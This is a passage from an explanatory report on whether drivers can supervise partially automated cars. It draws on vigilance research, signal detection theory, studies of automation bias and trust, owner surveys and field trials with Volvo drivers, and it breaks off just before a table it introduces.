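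The best arrangement in his model changed during the takeoff. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority because there is time to judge. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the best choice depends on the circumstances. He also considered a display that showed the pilot "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting the engine failure. In a later experiment with two colleagues, this display alone led to less accurate decisions than transferring authority did. The model's result depends on its assumptions about pilots and sensors, but it contradicts the rule that a person should have final authority at every moment.

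AEB already works this way in cars. It acts without the driver's approval because there is no time to get it, much as Inagaki's computer would near V1. A designer can justify giving a system that authority only when its confidence in what it has detected is high. Otherwise the decision stays with the driver, however little time is left, as it does with Ford's AEB when there are stationary vehicles on a dark, fast road.

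Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, compared four ways of dividing the work in simulated airliner approaches, from mostly manual to highly automated. He separately counted the extra monitoring that arises when one party carries out a function and another is responsible for the outcome. Level 2 driving creates the same extra work for as long as the system is on, because the car controls its steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for where it goes.

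## Can people stay vigilant while watching a machine that rarely fails?

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can monitor a quiet display for more than about half an hour goes back to research on radar operators in the Second World War. People watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A driver supervising ACC and lane centring has a similar job. Some drivers may not want to pay attention, but the laboratory research is mostly about people who are trying to.

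### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the demands on tank crews, reports that the aircrews missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to care about the result. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

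Mackworth had people watch a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in small, equal jumps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in 30 minutes. At either rate, at least 99% of the jumps were ordinary.

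In the two-hour sessions, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces early results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

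Shalev concludes that maintaining performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity". That is fair if it means maintaining the initial level, but the average observer in these experiments still caught more than half of the signals at the end. The half-hour figure marks roughly when performance stops getting much worse. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If driving follows the same pattern, even a 15-minute trip is long enough to affect a driver's vigilance.

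Two variations tested whether observers could do better. In one, they waited for instructions by telephone, and after an hour a message encouraged them to try harder. Detection rose sharply. In the other, Mackworth told them to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, which had no effect. The telephone result suggests that observers had unused ability, though the interruption may have helped more than the encouragement did.

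### Failing to see and hesitating to report

An observer who misses a double jump may have noticed nothing, or may have noticed something and decided that it wasn't enough to report. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from Mackworth's detection rates alone, but they can with signal detection theory, which also takes false alarms into account.

In this theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Real signals give more on average, but the amounts vary and overlap with those from harmless events. The observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from harmless events. If both vary equally and follow a normal curve, researchers can calculate sensitivity and the criterion, c, from two percentages:

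d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of signals that the observer reports. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 84% becomes about +1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report anything.

Here are some invented figures for a driver watching for hazards:

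| | Hazards reported | Harmless events reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, if less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Later, if more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

The driver misses the same number of hazards in both of the later cases. A less sensitive driver has become worse at telling a stopped van from a shadow, while a more cautious driver can tell them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before intervening.

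This method needs false alarms, but most observers in vigilance experiments make very few. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a false-alarm rate already near zero has little room to fall, so growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. Suppose an observer reports 84% of signals and mistakenly reports one in 1,000 harmless events. If the observer becomes more cautious by the same amount as the driver in the table, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to about one in 6,000. An experiment with 1,000 harmless events can hardly detect that drop in false alarms.

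Researchers have argued about the two explanations since 1963, when one pair of experimenters attributed changes in performance during a watch to caution and another found a clear loss of sensitivity. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. Caution grew in all his conditions, but sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in many other tasks too, but the shortage of false alarms may have produced some of those losses.

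In a 2016 experiment, participants watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the experimenters included names of other animals, which tempted people into false alarms. When the experimenters compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to only these tempting words, they found that people had become more cautious over time but no less sensitive. Critics replied that this ignored much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate also think it goes too far to reject sensitivity losses altogether.

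A third possibility is that the observer has briefly stopped watching. A daydreaming observer misses signals and raises no false alarms, which can resemble caution combined with lower sensitivity in the data. A 2021 study estimated all three by measuring how detection changed with signal strength, and found evidence for each. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), later studies using the same method found good evidence only for caution and lapses of attention.

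Observers may become more cautious about reporting signals because they learn how rare the signals are. They often start by reporting more signals than there are, then cut back until their reports match the real rate. An analysis of 30 published studies suggested that this explains much of the increase in caution. Similarly, a driver whose car has handled every slow vehicle for months has learned that it will probably handle the next one. The driver may be right about the odds but still wait too long to step in the one time the car doesn't brake.

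### Does watching exhaust attention, or let it wander?

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at keeping watch. Some think watching is hard work that uses up a limited capacity for attention faster than the person can restore it. Others think it is so easy that the person becomes less alert or starts thinking about something else.

The exhaustion account fits several experiments in which having to watch more intensively made detection worse. Detection falls further when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. It is also worse when events come at irregular times, so observers can't rest briefly between them. People who had to monitor three displays at once got worse from the first signal. People also usually describe vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, which would be odd if the problem were that the tasks are too easy.

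Monotony explains better than exhaustion why Mackworth's telephone call improved detection, since the call gave no one a rest. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. That seems a short time to restore an exhausted capacity, though it may be enough to bring back a wandering mind. Other researchers had people watch between six and 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although these observers missed many signals throughout. Stimulants also reduce the decline, and caffeine did so even in jumping spiders.

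Some of this evidence fits both accounts. A half-hour break should help whether a person is exhausted or bored. High workload ratings may reflect the effort of fighting boredom, so they do not show that anything has run out. Klein and Feltmate agree with earlier reviewers that no single theory will explain every result and that several causes often act together.

So giving a supervising driver more to do could help or hurt. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which a small increase in mental demand prevented the decline, while a larger one brought it back. A driver on an empty motorway at night is probably closer to the monotonous case. In dense traffic, the driver has many more harmless events to check, and exhaustion becomes a more plausible explanation for a decline.

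### Detecting the failures of a reliable machine

A supervisor watches a machine that is supposed to deal with the signal, whereas Mackworth's observers watched for the signal directly. The machine's past performance affects how closely the supervisor checks it. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people supervising automation with constant reliability to people supervising automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures, an effect the experimenters called complacency.

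The result suggests that consistent automation gives people less reason to check it, even when it isn't perfect. This is awkward for carmakers, who work hard to make their systems consistent. That doesn't mean they should make them erratic, since more failures would also give drivers more chances to miss one.

The same experiments also provide strong evidence that people can monitor automation. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They became complacent only when they had other tasks as well. They may have been shifting their attention to the work that seemed to need it most, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

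Those participants could expect further failures. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rarer event, a single failure in a 30-minute flight simulation. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, a set of online research notes that summarises the paper, people who also had to track a target and manage fuel were more likely to detect the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the system did equally well in both periods, but a third group, who did only a simple visual vigilance task, got worse. Having a single task is therefore not enough to prevent the decline, which also depends on what the person is looking at.

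It isn't clear which of these groups a driver resembles. Officially, supervision is the Level 2 driver's only task while the system is on. But drivers also have a route to follow and passengers to talk to, and the road has far more to look at than a clock or an engine gauge.

### Watching an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested this more directly in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They rated the task as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

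This fall is larger than the 10% in Mackworth's first half-hour, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The participants had been told to look for hazards, so confusion about their job is an unlikely explanation for the result.

A follow-up by the same group examined how the demands of the task affected hazard detection. After 40 minutes, participants' ability to respond to hazards that the automation could not detect had fallen by up to 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automated systems are completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". The experiments support his claim for simulated driving, but they don't measure how often drivers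 miss hazards on real roads.

People also get worse at spotting hazards during long periods of manual driving, so a decline in an automated car does not prove that the automation caused it. It matters more whether the decline is larger than in manual driving. Visual Expert, a commentator's website on human perception, cites a 2022 paper by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton as evidence that it is, and suggests that this is because drivers of automated cars rarely need to intervene.

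Some of the loss in vigilance may not depend on time. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a 2017 study, measured attention by the brain's electrical responses to events and reported that it fell within short periods of Level 2 driving. If attention drops soon after the driver switches the system on, limiting how long people supervise would solve only part of the problem. However, a driver whose brain response weakens may still have enough attention to notice hazards.

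Other evidence is more encouraging. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave participants visual tasks of different lengths before showing them a road scene, which sometimes contained a hazard. Participants pressed a button as soon as they detected one. How long they had looked away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected, or how quickly. The researchers concluded that such hazards capture attention automatically when they are in front of the driver.

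Glaser and colleagues showed that people can recognise an obvious danger without having followed the traffic beforehand. Their result is less informative about vigilance, because participants were responding to a new scene after a distraction, not after watching an uneventful road. Drivers also need to notice some hazards early, because by the time a stopped van is obvious, there may be too little road left to brake.

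### Is half an hour a limit?

Laboratory signals are usually brief and faint, whereas a stopped lorry is large and looks larger as the car approaches. Observers detect stronger signals more often, and their performance declines less over time. Lengthening a signal also improves detection, up to about four seconds. A driver therefore has a good chance of seeing many hazards that would be much harder to detect if they were as brief and faint as laboratory signals.

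Practice can also help. In one 1981 experiment, people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Experienced drivers may recognise brake lights or a pedestrian automatically, but they haven't practised recognising when their ACC has ignored a stationary vehicle, which looks the same from the driver's seat as one it is about to brake for.

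Staying vigilant is harder in real driving than in the laboratory because failures are rarer. Mackworth's observers had a signal about every two minutes. A partially automated car may go for months without an error that needs the driver, and no 40-minute experiment can reproduce that. Experiments that varied how often signals occurred found that people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer. People who had practised with rare signals, as owners of reliable cars do for long periods, also did worse later than people who had practised with frequent ones, even when both groups then faced the same rate.

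Real danger might keep drivers more alert than a simulator does, because participants in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt. The radar operators' detection declined even though they were hunting submarines in wartime. But their targets were faint blips on a screen, so this result doesn't settle how well a frightened driver would watch a road. Klein and Feltmate urge caution in applying results from controlled detection tasks to everyday situations.

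People get worse at monitoring, often within 15 minutes, but how much worse varies greatly with the task, and they can recover quickly after an interruption. The claim that monitoring is impossible after half an hour is therefore wrong if taken literally. Bainbridge's argument about design does not require monitoring to become impossible, though, because a partial decline can be enough to change which tasks a designer should leave to a person.

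A drop in vigilance can change whether a human or a machine is the better choice, depending on how common hazards are. In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, the human was better when there was one hazard per 1,000 occasions, with an expected cost of 0.210 against the machine's 0.250. If the human then detects 30% fewer hazards, as in the 2018 simulator experiment, the miss rate rises from 20% to 44% and the human's expected cost rises to 0.450, making the machine clearly better. With only one hazard per 5,000 occasions, the same drop in detection raises the human's expected cost from 0.050 to 0.098, still less than half of the machine's 0.210.

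## What makes people willing or unwilling to supervise?

Whether drivers supervise an assisted car depends on how much they trust it, what they have learned from earlier trips, and what they gain or lose by looking away. Unlike participants in vigilance experiments, who have agreed to watch while an experimenter records what they miss, a driver on the way home from work has nobody recording their lapses and usually has a phone within reach. Researchers have observed some of this behaviour, mostly in simulators. For the rest they rely on self-reports, and people can be wrong about how carefully they watch.

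### How trust forms and drifts

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, so a driver can trust the car and still watch the road, or distrust it and read a message anyway.

People base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information:

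- performance, meaning what the machine has done so far;
- process, meaning how it works;
- purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do.

A new owner has seen little of the system's performance and probably doesn't know how the radar treats stationary objects. The remaining basis for trust is the system's purpose, which the owner may infer from the car's name, the advertisements and what the salesperson said. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of this kind of trust.

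Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that it should be specific, varying with the machine's different functions and with the situation. For example, a driver who rightly trusts ACC to follow moving traffic should not trust it to brake for a stationary van at 70 mph. People can make such distinctions. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those operators had seen the fault, whereas a driver may never have seen ACC ignore a stationary vehicle.

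Trust changes over time because it affects the evidence people collect. People who rely on a machine get to see it work, which increases their trust. They may then check it less often, miss its occasional faults and trust it still more. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

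Distrust also reinforces itself, because someone who distrusts a machine doesn't use it and so never sees it work well. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Two drivers whose trust differs only slightly at first may therefore end up with one using the system on every trip and the other never switching it on.

Trust also changes gradually. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that an equation with this kind of inertia accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. A simplified rule shows the idea:

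new trust = old trust + k × (latest experience − old trust)

If a trouble-free trip counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and k, the speed of learning, is 0.1, a driver who starts with a trust of 0.5 reaches 0.94 after 20 good trips. One failure brings that down to 0.85, and nine more good trips restore it. The rule uses the trip as the driver experienced it, so if the car drifts towards the next lane and recovers while the driver is reading a message, the trip still counts as 1.

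### What hundreds of uneventful trips teach

In a car without lane centring, a driver who looks down for several seconds will probably look up to find the car off-centre. Drivers learn from this small, immediate penalty to keep their glances short. Lane centring removes the penalty, but drivers still get the reward of seeing what is on their phones. People tend to repeat behaviour that is rewarded and not penalised, so uneventful driving can train drivers to look away even if they never decide to stop supervising.

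Suppose a car makes a serious error on one trip in 1,000 and its owner makes 500 trips a year (both figures are invented). If p is the chance of an error on each trip, the chance of seeing no errors in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Trips | Time | Chance of having seen no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 weeks | 90% |
| 500 | 1 year | 61% |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 37% |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 14% |

Half of owners would get through 692 trips, or nearly 17 months, without a serious error, and most would have formed their habits by then.

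Looking away leads to trouble much less often than the system makes an error, because the two have to coincide. Suppose a driver makes 500 ten-minute trips a year and looks away 30 times per trip, for two seconds each time, which adds up to a tenth of the trip. If the system makes one error every 1,000 trips, at a random moment, an error will happen while the driver is looking away about once in 10,000 trips. That is once in 20 years, or once in 300,000 glances away. Among 100,000 such drivers, however, it would happen about 5,000 times a year. Some of those drivers would look up in time, and others would crash.

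A trouble-free year is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If a car made a serious error once every 167 trips on average, or three times a year, one owner in 20 would still see no serious errors in the first year.

Minor errors are more common and might teach drivers to be careful. Many owners have told researchers that they suddenly had to take over because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Such a scare may make a driver watch more closely, but it may also persuade the driver that there is always time to recover.

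Drivers learn from a car that responds promptly and consistently. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a 2024 study of how drivers adapt to attention warnings over time. She said drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in which they could do other things. Because the warnings come every time, unlike the car's errors, drivers soon know how much inattention the car allows.

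### Effort, phones and a dull job

Watching also takes effort, as participants in the 2018 simulator study reported. People can avoid some of that effort by relying on an automatic aid. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

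The psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether an automatic aid makes people check less. In an experiment for NASA, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six. In *Automation*, Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

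Excessive trust doesn't easily explain this observed behaviour. The experimenter had told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The students even underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it nearly four times on average. Yet they reported trying just as hard as the other group, so a survey about their effort would not have revealed the problem.

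Phones tempt drivers to stop watching the road. Homendy said that she often uses ACC in her own car but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted". She was speaking only for herself, but her judgement fits the owner surveys, in which people say they text or eat more with partial automation than without it. The phone is equally tempting in either case, so the difference is probably that the car makes looking away feel less risky. The roads could also partly explain it, if owners mostly switch the system on where driving is easy.

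Drivers don't always look away from the road more when part of the driving is automated. Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, tracked the gaze of 29 people in a simulator who could turn ACC on and off. On the motorway stretches, they looked at the centre of the road 75.8% of the time with ACC on and 71.9% with it off. These drivers still had to steer, and each stretch lasted only about five minutes. They also chose when to use ACC, so they may have used it where there was less to look at elsewhere. And a steady gaze doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention to the road, because the same drivers' gaze became more concentrated while they did mental arithmetic.

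People's willingness to supervise also depends on the quality of the job. Bainbridge's story of night-shift operators who switched their plant to manual control is only an anecdote, but it shows people avoiding a dull job with heavy responsibility. Drivers are in a somewhat similar position. They get no credit when nothing goes wrong, and most of the blame if they miss the one error that matters. They can switch the system off as the operators did, but most presumably bought it to have less to do.

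Losing skill may make people even less willing to step in. Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the machine was low, and tended to use the automatic controller when they lacked confidence in themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced people's trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A driver who has lost confidence in their own driving may likewise trust the car when they should brake.

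### What names and advertisements lead drivers to believe

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. It published the results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) gives a fuller account.

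| | Super Cruise (GM) | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan/Infiniti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners surveyed | 200 | 202 | 202 |
| Hands on the wheel | Not required for long periods | Required | Required |
| Comfortable treating it as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Can lock out an inattentive driver | Yes | Yes | No |

Users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT all said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to report taking their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Many also said they could do things unrelated to driving better and more often with the system on. Super Cruise users were the most likely to think the system made these activities safer.

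All of these findings are self-reported. "Comfortable treating it as self-driving" describes an attitude, and some of the 53% may still watch the road closely. Others may do things that they wouldn't admit to in a survey. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which is closer to a record of behaviour. That figure is also uncertain, because some of them confused a brief suspension with a lockout.

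IIHS thought names and marketing had probably contributed to the differences between the groups. "Autopilot" suggests an airliner, while "Assist" suggests help for a driver. Television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reported that Nissan agreed its system's name clearly communicates that the system is an aid. Tesla did not respond to requests for comment, but had previously said that Autopilot requires a fully attentive driver and does not make the car autonomous.

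The owner survey can't separate the effect of a system's name from the effects of everything else about the car. Super Cruise users were the most comfortable, although nothing in that name suggests a car that drives itself. The hands-free design and the advertisements are plausible reasons. ProPILOT Assist lets the driver adjust the steering without suspending lane centring, which may keep its users more involved. The owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were men over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and ProPILOT owners were divided about equally between men and women. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose a system that seems to offer that. For these reasons, Mueller and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to other owners.

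An earlier IIHS survey, from 2019, better isolated the effect of names by giving about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems and no other details. Of these drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist. The respondents came from the general public, so their answers reflect first impressions more than experience. Autopilot was also by far the best-known system, so respondents may have been recalling news stories or videos about it.

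Together, the surveys suggest that a system's name can shape what people expect before they use it. After that, what the car lets them do probably matters more. Few people thought, from the name "Super Cruise" alone, that they could let go of the wheel, but its regular users do let go, as the system allows, and they are the most likely to treat it as self-driving. A more modest name might therefore correct a buyer's first impression but do little to change habits formed over hundreds of trips.

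### Does accountability make people check?

If people skip checks because nothing happens when they do, they might check more when they have to answer for their performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in 2000. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias than those who did not. They missed fewer events that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions less often.

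*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes another experiment, in which 52 students identified enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were accountable. Accountability seems to have made them more careful about an aid that was often wrong. Drivers have the opposite problem because their cars are nearly always right.

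Making people accountable had less effect on airline pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more. That could mean that a sense of responsibility improves checking, or that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, when they compared pilots whose sense of accountability they had not assigned.

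More recent work concerns generative AI in offices and customer service. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants and concluded that people leave AI output unchecked mainly because nobody holds them accountable for checking it. The problem was worse when the task was complex or the workload heavy. When people were answerable for the outcome, complacency was less strongly linked to following wrong output. But an employer can require workers to check a written answer before sending it, and can inspect whether they did. Supervising a car involves no such separate step, and a driver who supervises well may leave no record of having done so.

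Drivers are already legally accountable, but usually only after a crash. Nobody reviews the thousands of trips on which they looked away and nothing happened. Participants in the experiments, by contrast, could expect someone to ask about their performance that same day. A prompt from the car within seconds of a long glance away from the road is closer to those conditions than a warning in the manual is, but it makes drivers accountable only for where they look.

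### Is looking away reasonable?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who worked with Lee on trust, argued that monitoring a reliable machine only now and then can be optimal. Watching takes attention from other work, so a sensible operator weighs that loss against the chance of a failure and checks a very reliable machine rarely. Even an ideal operator will then miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove the carelessness that the word "complacency" suggests.

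The evidence on personality supports Moray to some extent. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency detected 53.4% of the failures of consistently reliable automation, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say this needs more research. At the least, employers and carmakers can't expect to solve the problem by finding people with the right character. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats technical design and organisations as influences on automation bias alongside the user.

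Researchers can test whether people monitor optimally if they know what is lost by monitoring too much or too little. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared it with how participants had behaved in earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that led to greater losses, so they were less attentive than was optimal under the model.

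The evidence from Skitka's students is mixed. Those with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, so relying on the aid was a good policy overall. But the aided students missed events that the gauges plainly showed, and they gained nothing measurable from checking less. An ideal operator would have used the spare attention for something else, whereas the aided students were no better than the unaided students at keeping their symbol on the target.

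For a driver, the comparison depends on how much a glance away is worth and how much a crash costs. In the earlier example, one glance in 300,000 coincided with a serious error. If each glance is worth one cent to the driver, looking away is worthwhile only if the average loss from such a coincidence is below $3,000. A motorway crash can cost far more, so on these figures the driver should keep watching, even though they might drive for 20 years without a glance coinciding with a serious error. If serious errors were 1,000 times rarer, the break-even loss would be $3 million and Moray's argument would be much stronger.

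No driver can do this calculation, because carmakers don't tell owners how often their systems fail in each situation, and a driver's own experience is far too short to measure it. A driver who judges by experience alone will underestimate the risk until the first serious error. The driver also gets the benefit of reading the message, but a crash would harm the people in the stopped car ahead as well. Looking away can therefore seem reasonable to the driver even when it does more harm than good overall.

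## How do drivers behave when they use these systems on real roads?

Surveys depend on owners remembering and admitting what they do, and people in a simulator know that they can't crash. Researchers have therefore put cameras in cars and recorded people on their ordinary trips, a method called naturalistic driving research. Most of these studies have found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when a Level 2 system is on. But the best-known results are based on very little driving, and some studies have found no such increase.

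### How a field study works

Virginia Tech's 100-car study of 2005 became a model for later studies of drivers on real roads. According to Jalopnik's *Why The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study May Be The Most Important Ever Conducted*, researchers fitted cars with unobtrusive cameras and sensors and recorded 241 drivers, most of them in their own cars, over about two million miles. Inattention played a part in about 80% of the recorded crashes, far more than the quarter or so that experts had believed.

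A study of assisted driving also needs a record of whether the system is on. In a series of trials with Volvo S90 saloons, IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used software to read the instrument panel's status icons from video. Another camera filmed the driver from above. Trained analysts noted from the footage when drivers handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or had both hands off the wheel (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024, *Rinse and repeat*). An action had to last at least half a second to count. The researchers left out footage that was too dark to code and kept only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads, so their results apply mainly to motorway driving in daylight.

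Field studies use four main measures, and each can miss something:

| Measure | How researchers record it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | Analysts or an eye tracker classify each glance | A driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else |
| Hands off the wheel | Analysts watch the driver's hands on video | A driver who holds the wheel and reads a phone |
| Secondary tasks (anything unrelated to driving) | Analysts mark eating, grooming, and use of a phone or touchscreen | Daydreaming, or a long look at the scenery |
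| Drowsiness | Analysts or software look for signs such as drooping eyelids | Tiredness that doesn't show in the face |

Video can also be misleading. One Volvo driver repeatedly went more than 20 seconds without a hand on the wheel at over 55 mph, with lane centring off. Closer inspection showed that the driver was steering with a leg, which the analysts counted as steering.

Researchers compare the same people with the system on and off, so that differences between cautious and careless drivers don't distort the result. They usually report an odds ratio. The odds of an activity are the share of time drivers spend on it divided by the share they don't. One group of Volvo drivers did secondary tasks for 15.2% of their manual driving and 31.8% of their assisted driving. The odds were 0.152 / 0.848 = 0.18 and 0.318 / 0.682 = 0.47, so the odds ratio was 2.6. But the share of time they spent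 on those tasks was only 2.1 times as large with the system on. Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" exaggerates the difference when an activity is common.

### The first Volvo trial

In the first trial, ten volunteers from Massachusetts borrowed a Volvo S90 for a month. The car had ACC and Pilot Assist, which combines ACC with lane centring and requires the driver's hands on the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the volunteers were at first about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

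IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage, had all of it recoded, and raised those figures to more than 3 times and 17 times. The researchers also dropped their results for ten other volunteers, who had driven a Range Rover Evoque with ACC, because that footage had not gone through the same checks.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) published the corrected analysis in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel, so they did not count drivers who were only lost in thought. With ACC alone, the volunteers were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less. This would make sense if having to steer discourages drivers from looking down for long. However, only four of the ten drivers used ACC alone once they were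 familiar with the car, and they did so infrequently.

IIHS's correction presents the figure of 17 as a comparison with the beginning of the trial, but a later reanalysis of the same ten drivers gives a smaller figure for that comparison. The odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 9.6 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, and 17.4 times those in manual driving. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3.4 to 88, so the increase is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

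The interval is so wide partly because the drivers hardly used the system. The researchers had about one hour of usable footage from the last two weeks with Pilot Assist on, across all ten drivers. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that footage, which is less than four minutes, or about 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds each.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

IIHS and MIT continued the trial with more volunteers until 2019. During that time Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice at routine services, although the researchers had not asked for it. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, therefore analysed the 29 drivers in three groups:

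- Group A, ten drivers, took part before either update. These are the drivers from the first trial.
- Group B, ten drivers, took part after an update that kept the automatic steering on in more places, such as past exits without lane lines.
- Group C, nine drivers, took part after a further update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.

The table shows how much of their time the drivers spent on secondary tasks that occupied their eyes and hands, and how much they spent with both hands off the wheel.

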